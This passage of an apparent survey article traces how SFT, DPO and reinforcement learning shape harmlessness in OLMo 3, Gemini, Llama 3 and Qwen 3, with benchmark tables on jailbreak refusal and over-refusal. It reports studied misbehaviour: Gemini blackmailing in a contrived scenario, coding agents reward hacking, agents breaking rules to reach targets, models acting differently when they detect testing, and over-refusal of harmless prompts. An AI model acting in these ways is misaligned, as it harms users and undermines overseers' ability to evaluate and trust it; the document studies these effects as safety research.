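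About 4% of the examples in the first round (some 90,000) and about 5% in the second (110,000) had safety prompts. These shares are close to the 5% rule of thumb for refusals, though some of the prompts are harmless and the model should answer them.

The OLMo team compared this route with starting Instruct's SFT from the base model. Going through Think first raised the average on ten general benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The comparison included no safety test, so it doesn't show whether the second round alone would have brought the unsafe rate down to 3.0%.

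The two SFT models differ far more on jailbreaks than on plain requests. Ettinger and colleagues tested both on DoAnythingNow, which wraps harmful requests in a role-play jailbreak, and on the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. Think SFT refused 19.3% of the DoAnythingNow prompts and Instruct SFT refused 90.0%. On WildJailbreak, they refused 23.4% and 80.9%, respectively.

Both models were trained by the same method on safety prompts from the same three datasets, but with different answers. For Think, the team had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and a new answer to each safety prompt, and earlier work cited by Latif and colleagues found that R1-class models refuse less reliably. Instruct was trained on direct answers without reasoning, and it also had the extra round of SFT. These results can't separate the effects of R1's answers, the reasoning and the extra round. They do show that SFT doesn't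 always make a model equally safe, since about four in five DoAnythingNow prompts worked on Think after one round.

After RL, Think was still unsafe more often than Instruct, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce gaps this large. Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gaps to reasoning, because the branches also differed in data and training objectives.

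### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The RL-Zero models show how reinforcement learning affects harmlessness without prior SFT. Their rewards were unrelated to safety. The math and code versions used the usual automatic checks. The instruction-following version was rewarded for meeting every constraint in the prompt, such as a required format. In the general version, a language model graded the quality of the answer. The mixed version combined all four rewards.

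| Reward | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Math | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| *Base model, for comparison* | *39.0%* | *35.4%* |
| General | 55.7% | 59.3% |

Both SFT models are safer than any of the five on SORRY-Bench. The instruction-following version comes close to Think SFT there and almost matches it on AILuminate.

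The general version is the easiest to explain because the grading prompt, which Ettinger and colleagues print, covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and detail, but not harm. A model that learns to write fuller, more relevant answers will write them for harmful requests too. Anthropic's helpful-only assistant also became more harmful as RLHF continued.

The low rate of the instruction-following version is harder to explain. The training may have strengthened refusals that the base model already produced some of the time. Or the model may have learned to satisfy the stated constraints with text of little use, which a judge would also mark as safe. SORRY-Bench's own judge also gave this version a low fulfilment rate on harmful requests (18.1%, against 89.0% for the general version), but a low rate doesn't prove that the model refused. When Latif and colleagues sampled from Instruct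 SFT with enough randomness, its fulfilment rate fell to zero because the output had turned to nonsense.

A training stage without safety data can change the unsafe rate, contrary to the assumption in the first section's invented example. The five RL-Zero models were trained with rewards that ignored harm, and the change in their SORRY-Bench rates ranged from a 29-point drop to a 17-point rise. But these models don't show whether reinforcement learning could replace SFT as the main source of harmlessness. Testing that would require training the OLMo base model with a reward for safe answers, which none of the five had.

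### OLMo 3.1 Think: when the last stage added most

Up to this point SFT has taken nearly all the credit. The larger Think model, with 32 billion parameters, is a clear exception. Ettinger and colleagues released two versions of it, 3.0 and 3.1, and report these scores (higher is better in every row):

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, version 3.0 | RL, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: safe answers | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 |
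| DoAnythingNow: refusals | 16.7 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 54.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts: refusals | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts: answered | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| Average of six safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

HarmBench consists of 320 harmful requests, most of them plainly worded. After SFT, the model gave a safe answer to two thirds of them. Its score rose 3.2 points with DPO, 3.8 with the reinforcement learning in version 3.0, and a further 16.2 in version 3.1.

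There is no base-model score on these tests, so we can calculate only an upper limit on SFT's share of the net gain. That share would be largest if the base model had scored zero. SFT therefore accounts for at most 66.5/89.7, or 74%, of the gain on HarmBench. On the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, it accounts for at most 17.6/71.7, or 25%, so at least three quarters of this model's gain on those prompts came after SFT.

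Version 3.1 differed from the first release in how long it was trained. The team continued the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300, with further passes over the same prompts, and stopped because they ran out of computing time. They added no new safety data, and the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning set had no safety category. About 29% were on following precise instructions, 29% on mathematics, 22% on code and 20% on general chat. The objective had no KL penalty.

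Ettinger and colleagues don't explain why more training on mathematics and formatting would make a model resist jailbreaks. When they discuss version 3.1, they focus on mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and describe most other results as largely unchanged, although the safety average rose by 15 points.

The safety gain may have come from training on instruction following. The safest RL-Zero model was trained on it, and version 3.1 also improved most in that area, from 47.6 to 68.1 on a test called IFBench. General chat prompts could also have contributed, because a third of them came from Tülu 3's SFT data, with reference answers attached. If some of those answers were refusals, the judge would have rewarded the model for refusing. But the general RL-Zero model, trained on prompts from the same chat pool, ended up less safe than the base model. The RL-Zero evidence is weak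 at best, because those models are smaller, start from the base model and were scored on different safety tests. Continuing the 32-billion-parameter run with one type of prompt removed at a time would show more directly which type affects safety.

Some of the gain comes from the model being more cautious overall. Version 3.0 refused 0.3% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and version 3.1 refused 7.7%. But refusals of the harmful prompts rose by 46 points, so the model also became much better at telling the two apart.

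This case is consistent with the Instruct results because Instruct had less room to improve after SFT. It gave unsafe answers to 13 SORRY-Bench prompts at that point, so later stages could fix at most 13. The Think model refused fewer than one in five jailbreaks after SFT. The smaller Think model followed the same pattern with a smaller gain, scoring 67.8, 72.7 and 75.4 on HarmBench over the three stages.

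### Does DPO make the model less safe, or only less wary?

The rise in unsafe answers after DPO has an innocent explanation. SFT may leave a model too quick to refuse, and DPO may correct that, at the price of letting a few harmful requests through. Ettinger and colleagues tested both kinds of error, which makes it possible to check. Again, higher is better:

| Test | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 32B SFT | 32B DPO |
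|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts: answered | 88.1 | 96.4 | 86.9 | 99.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts: refusals | 80.9 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 51.5 |
| DoAnythingNow: refusals | 90.0 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 84.9 |
| StrongReject: resistance to jailbreaks | 93.5 | 89.2 | 95.5 | 89.3 |
| HarmBench: safe answers | 87.7 | 94.3 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| XSTest: harmful and harmless prompts told apart | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 95.1 |

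Over-refusal did fall after DPO. On WildJailbreak, the smaller Instruct model answered 8.3 points more of the harmless prompts, but it also refused 8.4 points fewer of the harmful ones. It had become more likely to answer any prompt written like a jailbreak, and no better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The result was worse for the larger model, which answered 12.7 points more of the harmless prompts but refused 32.0 points fewer of the harmful ones.

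DPO improved results on undisguised requests, raising HarmBench and XSTest scores at both model sizes. The smaller model's six-test average obscures this effect. It rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 because a loss on DoAnythingNow offset the gain on HarmBench.

Part of the apparent loss could come from the scoring. DoAnythingNow and WildJailbreak count refusals, so an answer that redirects a harmful request to something harmless without refusing counts as a failure. But safety scores also fell on StrongReject, which measures how far an answer complies with the forbidden request. Latif and colleagues also had their judge check for harmful help rather than refusals, and all their prompts are meant to be harmful, so the increase from 4.8% to 8.9% on AILuminate after DPO can't be only a reduction in over-refusal.

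The way the OLMo team built its preference pairs suggests a cause. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, regardless of subject. The team wanted a clear difference in general quality. About 10% of the Instruct prompts were safety prompts, but on the team's own tests Qwen 3 32B refused only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts when it answered without reasoning. For such prompts, the preferred answer may often have been the one that helped more competently with the harmful request. In other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the best of four answers, so this can be only part of the explanation.

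The team also ran DPO without the safety prompts, which could have shown how much those prompts affect safety. They report the resulting model's scores on nine general benchmarks, where the average dropped from 54.3 to 51.0, but not on any safety test.

DPO on pairs made for safety has a different effect. *How I Aligned Your Model* further trained the finished OLMo 3 7B Instruct on multilingual safety data, first with SFT and then with DPO. It tested the model at each step on translated HarmBench requests and on harmless versions of those requests that differ only in the dangerous details.

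| Test (lower is better) | Finished Instruct model | After new SFT | After new DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Harmless twins refused | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| OR-Bench prompts refused | 52.5% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

SFT again accounted for most of the improvement on harmful requests, 17.2 of the 18.6 points, but it made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless twins. DPO then reduced both successful attacks and these refusals. So DPO doesn't have to trade safety for helpfulness, though this experiment added a new round of training to a finished assistant and doesn't show what the original DPO stage would have done with better pairs. The result also held only partly for Llama 3.1 8B, where DPO cut refusals of the harmless twins from 14.1% to 5.3% but slightly raised successful attacks, from 1.7% to 2.0%.

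Human raters agreed with the prompts' "harmless" labels only 65% of the time, so some refusals of those prompts were reasonable. On OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal, DPO nearly doubled OLMo's refusals, adding 23 percentage points. The researchers' judge considered about 20% of OR-Bench's prompts harmful. Even if the model had refused none of those before DPO and all of them afterwards, they would account for about 20 of the 23 points.

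## Gemini: supervised fine-tuning alone compared with the full pipeline

*Gemini* (2023), the first technical report on Google's commercial model family, credits RLHF with further gains over SFT alone. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes giving reinforcement learning more computing power than before. These reports give some reason to expect that much of the current models' safety comes from reinforcement learning.

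In June 2026, Engels, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The finding, published in *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, surprised them.

### The experiment

The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them only on Gemini's SFT data. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had been through the full pipeline.

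Comparing the checkpoints before and after the post-SFT stages gives the same result as ablating those stages together, because no training follows them that would have to be rerun. The experiment therefore directly measures what the later stages added, provided that its SFT run matched the one used in production.

The tests cover much more than refusals:

| Test | What the researchers measured |
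|---|---|
| Safety prompts | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, and over-refusal |
| Alignment dilemmas | How often the model makes the wrong decision in a dilemma posed in a single prompt |
| Evaluation awareness | How often the model notices that it is being tested |
| ODCV (outcome-driven constraint violations) | How often an agent breaks rules to reach a target |
| Reward hacking | How often a coding agent cheats when a script times its solution to a problem |
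| User logs | How often various behaviours appear in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from Google's AI Studio |

Engels and colleagues present the scores as a bar chart with 95% confidence intervals and describe the two sets of bars as remarkably similar. They don't give the numbers in the text, so we can't calculate a share of the gain as we could for OLMo 3.

Only the first test measures harmlessness as defined at the start, and it covers both kinds of error. If the later stages had made Gemini safer merely by making it refuse more, or more helpful by making it refuse less, over-refusal should have changed.

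The user logs are weaker evidence. Other models judged the responses, and the researchers warn that many of the cases these judges flagged were probably false alarms. False alarms make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose one model misbehaved in 0.5% of responses and the other in 1%, and the judge caught every case but also flagged 5% of the good responses. The measured rates would be about 5.5% and 6%, which would hide most of the twofold difference.

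Evaluation awareness affects how to read the other scores, though it isn't itself a harm. A model can behave worse when it knows it is being tested. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, an overview from the laboratory's safety team (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), mentions a case in which Gemini did so because it took the test to be about strategic skill.

The researchers limit their claim to Gemini and add that it may not hold for future versions. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) are slightly more cautious, attributing "many" rather than "most" of the properties to pretraining and SFT. They compare the finding with *Value Drifts*, a 2025 study that reached a similar result for Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Engels and colleagues conclude that SFT is a good place to intervene on Gemini's behaviour, and Shah and Farquhar list the work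 under a Google programme meant to change the production models.

### What similar scores can show

The title credits SFT, but the experiment can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining because, as one reader pointed out, the post doesn't include a score for the pretrained model alone. The comparison would look the same whether the pretrained Gemini was nearly as safe as the OLMo 3 base model, much safer, or much less safe.

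Similar scores also show only the net effect of everything after SFT. Later stages can move a score in opposite directions and leave it close to where it started, as DPO and reinforcement learning did for OLMo 3 Instruct on SORRY-Bench. A small net effect also doesn't mean that reinforcement learning could not have made Gemini safe on its own, because it started from a model that had already been through SFT. In the Constitutional AI experiments, preference training made models more harmless without any SFT before it, and the Gemini comparison doesn't rule out the same result for Gemini.

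There are reasons to expect reinforcement learning to leave some traits alone. Geodesic Research's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) works through a simple case. A model can complete a task in two ways, *a* and *b*, that earn the same top reward *r*, and it can also fail. The two ways differ in something the reward ignores, such as whether the model sounds happy or distressed while it writes code. If π is the probability of each outcome and *r̄* the average reward at that moment, then under idealised continuous training the balance between the two changes like this:

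$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=(\pi_a-\pi_b)(r-\bar r)$$

The second bracket is positive as long as the model sometimes fails, so whichever way was more common at the start becomes even more common. The model uses it more often, and each success reinforces it. Reinforcement learning then strengthens a tendency that came from SFT, even though succeeding that way earns no extra reward.

This fits the Gemini result only loosely. The equation predicts that common habits grow and rare ones shrink, but Gemini's scores hardly moved. A simpler explanation may be that the reinforcement learning tasks rarely involved the behaviours being tested. Geodesic Research suggests experiments to test both explanations and stresses that its toy model does not prove what happens in a language model.

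Engels and colleagues found similar rates of reward hacking before and after Gemini's later training stages, although this is the behavior one would most expect those stages to change. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating always gets the reward. The model may learn honest solutions first if cheating starts out rare, but with enough training it learns to cheat. Perhaps Gemini's rewards were hard to get by cheating, or the SFT data had already taught the model to cheat about as often as it would after the later stages.

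Behaviour learned in SFT does not always survive later training. De la Fuente and Conmy studied Qwen3-32B models that had been taught to follow a written set of principles through SFT on answers from Claude. The principles were meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, measured as the rate of murder and data theft in simulated scenarios. The good behaviour eroded after further SFT on unrelated, ordinary questions that Qwen itself had answered, but it lasted when the researchers mixed those answers in from the start. Gemini's scores stayed stable through Google's later training stages, but different stages might have undone what SFT taught.

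### Readers' objections

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post suggested that Google may just be bad at safety RL. If so, the finding reflects one company's training and is weak evidence of what RL can do. This explanation is hard to dismiss because longer RL made OLMo 3.1 Think considerably safer in the results in the previous section. The commenter's own example, the erratic early Bing chatbot Sydney, was less convincing. The commenter described it as a model with a little RL and not much else, but another reader replied that Sydney may have had only SFT, in which case it would support the opposite view.

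The same commenter suspected that the tests miss what reinforcement learning changes. Petri, the auditing tool behind the alignment dilemmas, normally has one model question another over many turns, but the researchers cut it down to single prompts, which wouldn't reveal a habit that builds up over a long task. Geodesic Research argues in its founding announcement that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, so failing to detect its effects would be a serious gap. But ODCV and the reward-hacking test do run the model as an agent, so the objection applies better to the dilemmas than to the whole set of tests.

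Two other readers asked what "SFT" covers. One asked whether it meant only fine-tuning on example answers from other sources, or everything trained with the same next-token loss, which would include context distillation of the kind Meta used. Under the broader meaning, it would be less surprising that SFT explains most of the result. The other reader asked whether the data and settings were exactly those of the production run. The post refers only to "the Gemini mixture".

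### Who wrote the SFT answers

SFT may be passing on what another model learned through reinforcement learning. The same question came up with Tülu 3's borrowed answers.

Google's reports show models playing a growing part in producing training data. In 2023, *Gemini* described SFT on demonstrations of the desired output, within a "data flywheel" that kept collecting human and AI feedback. *Gemma* (2024), on Google's smaller open models, mentions synthetic SFT data and describes filtering out answers that were unsafe or in which the model misidentified itself. By 2025, according to *Gemini 2.5*, Google was using the model itself to help with SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Google also had Gemini models attack Gemini, which produced thousands of examples an hour and let the company build new training sets quickly.

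None of this establishes who wrote the SFT data for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The clearest clue is in the follow-up to the June post, which traces two of Gemini's bad behaviors to "the SFT teacher model", meaning a model whose answers Gemini was trained to reproduce. The researchers don't name the teacher model.

An earlier Gemini would be a sensible teacher, because training on a very different model's answers can weaken the student. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned the small Qwen3.5-4B on answers that various models had rewritten. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5 lowered its score on GPQA, a hard science test, more than rewrites by Qwen3.5-4B itself or a larger Qwen did. A developer who wants to avoid this damage will look for a teacher in the same model family, and at Google a finished model from that family would have been through reinforcement learning.

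If Google used reinforcement learning to teach one Gemini model to handle dangerous requests well, then had that model write the SFT answers for the next, the new model would be safe straight after SFT and its own reinforcement learning would add little. In a comparison like the one above, SFT would appear to account for all of the new model's safety. That would be correct for the new model's training run, but the behaviour would have come from the earlier model's reinforcement learning. This would also weaken the complaint that Google's safety reinforcement learning does nothing.

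Other developers now deliberately pass behaviour between models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes current recipes that train many specialist models, then merge them into one model that learns from several teachers. In such a pipeline, a model's training no longer divides clearly into before and after RL.

### Swapping the answers between Gemini and OLMo

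*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), the follow-up by Engels and Nanda at Google DeepMind, started from a practical problem. If SFT causes a bad trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the SFT examples that show it, but this often worked surprisingly poorly. To find out why, the researchers looked at three traits of Gemini 3 Flash that were already present after SFT:

- **Blackmail:** how often the model resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.
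- **Date confusion:** how often it doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year.
- **Negative emotion:** how strongly it expresses distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

Blackmail is a form of misbehaviour by a model acting as an agent. The other two aren't harms in the sense used here, but they are useful for tracing how a trait gets into a model.

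The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of answers to them, changing nothing else. One set came with the OLMo data and was written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote one of the other three.

Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers but not when the answers came from the OLMo data. Since the pretrained model and the prompts were the same, the answers must have made the difference. The results with Kimi and GLM are consistent with this, because students tended to show more of a trait when their teacher had more of it. However, the students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often.

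The fine-tuned OLMo model almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so a lack of ability probably explains why it didn't blackmail anyone. But Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions, and was the least likely to act on it when it did.

The results for negative emotion were different. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with OLMo's, and it hardly depended on who wrote the answers. Pretraining also seems to contribute, since the OLMo base model showed significantly less negative emotion than the Gemini base model when both were trained on OLMo's data. This comparison is the closest the Gemini work comes to separating the effects of pretraining from those of SFT.

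The experiment supports the idea that SFT passes on a teacher's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the teacher acquired it. Gemini 3.1 Pro transmitted the traits and R1 helped write the answers that didn't, but both models had been through reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda conclude that once a teacher has a behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, it is easier to transfer to later models. Testing whether the good behaviour in Gemini's SFT data began in reinforcement learning would require a teacher from the same family that had never been through it.

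Date confusion may also be less specific to Gemini than the comparison suggests. In a quick test by one reader of the Google DeepMind post, two Gemma models didn't doubt the date much more than a Qwen model did.

### Why deleting examples failed and replacing them worked

Engels and Nanda next mixed the two sets of answers. When they chose prompts at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, while blackmail, a noisier measure, seemed to need fewer of them. Then they chose prompts by content. For date confusion they picked the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. The results had the same pattern for both traits:

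| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo data | Present |
| OLMo data | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Present |

Between 5% and 8% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait. Changing the answers to those prompts removed it, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

The SFT loss from the first section helps explain the difference. Deleting an example removes its term from the sum, so the model gets no specific training on prompts of that kind and answers them by generalising from the thousands of Gemini answers that remain. Replacing the example keeps the term but changes its target. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making the new answer more likely makes the old one less likely.

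It is less clear what the model learns from the remaining answers. They may contain traces of the trait too mild for a filter to catch. Or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is supposed to be, and that kind of assistant would also doubt the date. Engels and Nanda can't distinguish between these explanations. They do have evidence against subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data when both started from the same initial weights, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. For blackmail, Engels and Nanda suggest that Gemini is generally ready to play roles and treats the scenario as another role.

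Deleting the roleplay examples would have suggested that they contributed almost nothing to blackmail, though the swap shows that they could decide the outcome. Deletion can miss one cause when another is enough to produce the same result. An ablation that deletes a safety dataset and finds no change in the unsafe-response rate therefore doesn't show that the dataset can't affect that rate.

Almost every swap the researchers tried affected how often the model blackmailed, including one that involved only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the mixture. These prompts came from WildGuardMix, one of the safety datasets used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, and for each one, Gemini's answer or OLMo's was a refusal. The model blackmailed more often when trained on Gemini's answers to these prompts and OLMo's answers to everything else. Safety examples chosen for how they handle harmful requests can therefore make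 a model behave worse as an agent, and the researchers don't yet know which feature of the answers is responsible.

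## Llama 3 and Qwen 3 traced during training: why supervised fine-tuning can outweigh later stages

The Gemini experiment compared models at two points, just after SFT and at the end of training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) scored Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many checkpoints during training, so they could see how quickly a trait appeared and whether later training changed it. They found that SFT generally sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them much.

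The researchers use "values" to mean opinions on subjects such as immigration, so the study doesn't measure harmlessness. But they also tested an explanation for the pattern that could apply to harmlessness too. Two more explanations come from the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

### Measuring opinions during training

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each one separately on WildChat, about 256,000 examples from real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and on Alpaca, about 47,000 tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them particular opinions. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models further with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model.

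The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro also assessed 25,000 answers and chose the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time.

Averaging these probabilities over a topic's questions gives the model's share of supportive, neutral and opposing answers. If *v(s)* is the share for stance *s*, the drift magnitude between an earlier checkpoint *t* and a later one *t′* is

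$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s)$$

Drift time measures how quickly the share changes during a training stage. It is the fraction of the stage's training steps before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value in that stage.

The table gives the change in the share of neutral answers after SFT on WildChat:

| Model | Immigration | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +0.38 | +0.73 |
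| Llama 3 8B | +0.36 | +0.76 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +0.31 | +0.40 |

In all eight cases the drift time was 0.09, so the change was essentially complete within the first 9% of SFT. It may have happened even faster, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in a WildChat run of about 6,000, and 0.09 is probably the first checkpoint they looked at.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, by contrast, raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers on immigration by only 0.01 and its share of supportive answers by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the WildChat models picked up their neutrality from GPT-3.5, which was known for avoiding taking sides and refusing too often. As with Gemini's date confusion, the model that wrote the answers seems to matter more than the purpose of the dataset.

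### What preference training changed

For preference training, the researchers used about 61,000 pairs from each of two popular datasets. UltraFeedback rates answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. These are the changes in the neutral share for Llama 3 3B, first in SFT on WildChat and then in preference training on UltraFeedback:

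| Topic | SFT | then PPO | or DPO | or SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

SFT moved opinions more than any later stage on all three topics, but the later stages were not always weak. PPO reversed only 7% of SFT's shift on abortion, while SimPO reversed nearly all of SFT's shift on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift in preference training as minimal to none, which is fair for the abortion result but harder to accept for the climate change one.

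SFT also had more opportunity to change the models. It used four times as many examples as preference training, and its learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was 40 times that of PPO and SimPO and twice that of DPO. Part of its larger effect may therefore come from the additional examples and higher learning rate rather than from anything special about learning from example answers.

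*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found a similar imbalance in EvoLM-4B, a small model trained with SFT on mathematics and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights much less than SFT did. But a small change in the weights can still change behaviour a lot, so this doesn't settle which stage matters more for harmlessness.

### From opinions to harmlessness

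The 550 questions are not harmful requests, and a model's view of immigration is weak evidence of whether it will explain how to make a poison. The one direct link to harmlessness is through refusals, which would count as neutral because the judge's instructions give that label to answers that avoid taking a stance. Some of the neutrality learned from WildChat may therefore have been refusal.

Racism is the topic closest to harm, but its results were the opposite of what the training aimed for. When the researchers later trained Llama 3 3B with DPO to prefer answers that oppose racism, the share of answers scored as supporting it rose by 0.18, and when they trained it to prefer answers that support racism, that share fell by 0.07. Perhaps GPT-4o confused support for racism with support for action against it, or the model that wrote the racist training answers didn't fully comply.

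Preference training on HH-RLHF changed the models' opinions as little as training on UltraFeedback did, though Anthropic's own harmlessness comparisons had made its assistants significantly less harmful. These Llama and Qwen models may also have become less harmful without it showing in their opinions on abortion, which is another reason not to treat opinions and harmlessness as one trait.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values became stronger in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model during SFT and weaker during DPO. This is consistent with how the model's unsafe-response rates changed. It is also a counterexample to the idea that preference training doesn't change values.

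*Where do LLM values come from*, a LessWrong post about the same model, describes the test, which has 43,960 questions that each pose an implicit choice between two of 265 values. The researchers rank the values by how often the model favours them. These rankings partly measure refusal. In many leading models, the highest-ranked values are those that call for refusing (Claude models) or those that don't (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4). When the researchers rewrote the test to keep refusals out, the changes in values were still related to refusal, though less strongly.

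However, OLMo's values shifted less in its first round of SFT than in its second, while its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell by 30 points in the first round and only 6 in the second. A model can apparently learn to decline most harmful requests before the rest of its values have settled. So *Value Drifts* shows that SFT can set a trait early and that later stages may leave it unchanged, but we can't determine from its results how much of a model's harmlessness comes from SFT.

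### Pairs that don't differ in values

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that preference training moved opinions so little because of the data. In standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers often differ in style or tone but take the same stance. The researchers call the difference in values between the two answers the value gap.

The DPO loss for one pair shows why a small gap matters. If *w* is the preferred answer, *l* the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the SFT model, the loss is

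$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant the developer chooses. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If both answers favour more immigration, making the model more favourable to immigration raises both terms by about the same amount, so the difference hardly changes. Training on such a pair therefore does little to shift the model's opinion in either direction.

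Safety data can also contain pairs with little difference between the two answers. In Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, annotators labeled both answers safe or both unsafe in 82% of the pairs. That yes-or-no label doesn't measure degree, so one unsafe answer could still be worse than the other.

A dataset can also have clear gaps between preferred and rejected responses that point in opposite directions. *Where do LLM values come from* reports an experiment that trained the OLMo SFT model with DPO on only the "less safe" half of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The model ended up less safe than one trained on the full set, despite seeing half as many pairs, because the other half of the full set had limited the change.

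### What happened when the gap was wide

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data with a deliberately large gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was the preferred one, and in the other version the labels were swapped. These are the changes in the share of the preferred stance for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat:

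| Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| For immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Against immigration | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| For abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Against abortion | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

Preference training with DPO could now reverse what SFT had taught. After SFT on WildChat, the model stayed neutral on abortion. DPO then made it firmly support or firmly oppose abortion, depending only on which responses were labeled as preferred.

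The other topics don't support Bhatia and colleagues' interpretation of the immigration results, which is that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already leans towards and only partly instils one it doesn't. Averaged over all 11 topics, DPO raised the preferred stance by 0.42 when that stance was support and by 0.49 when it was opposition. A stance that starts out common has less room to grow, which may hide some amplification, but there is no general sign that DPO is less effective against the model's initial leaning.

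With the same data, PPO hardly moved the model, and SimPO moved it only towards support. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty and SimPO's modest changes to a margin in its loss. The learning rates may instead explain the difference from DPO, because DPO's was 20 times the rate used for PPO and SimPO. The drift also stayed about the same when they varied SimPO's margin, which also counts against the margin explanation.

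PPO had a larger effect when SFT used Alpaca instead of WildChat. PPO on the swapped labels then raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54, both more than DPO did. The paper lists identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B in this experiment, to two decimal places on every topic. Two different models are very unlikely to match that closely, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error. Whichever model the numbers belong to, they show that PPO can override SFT.

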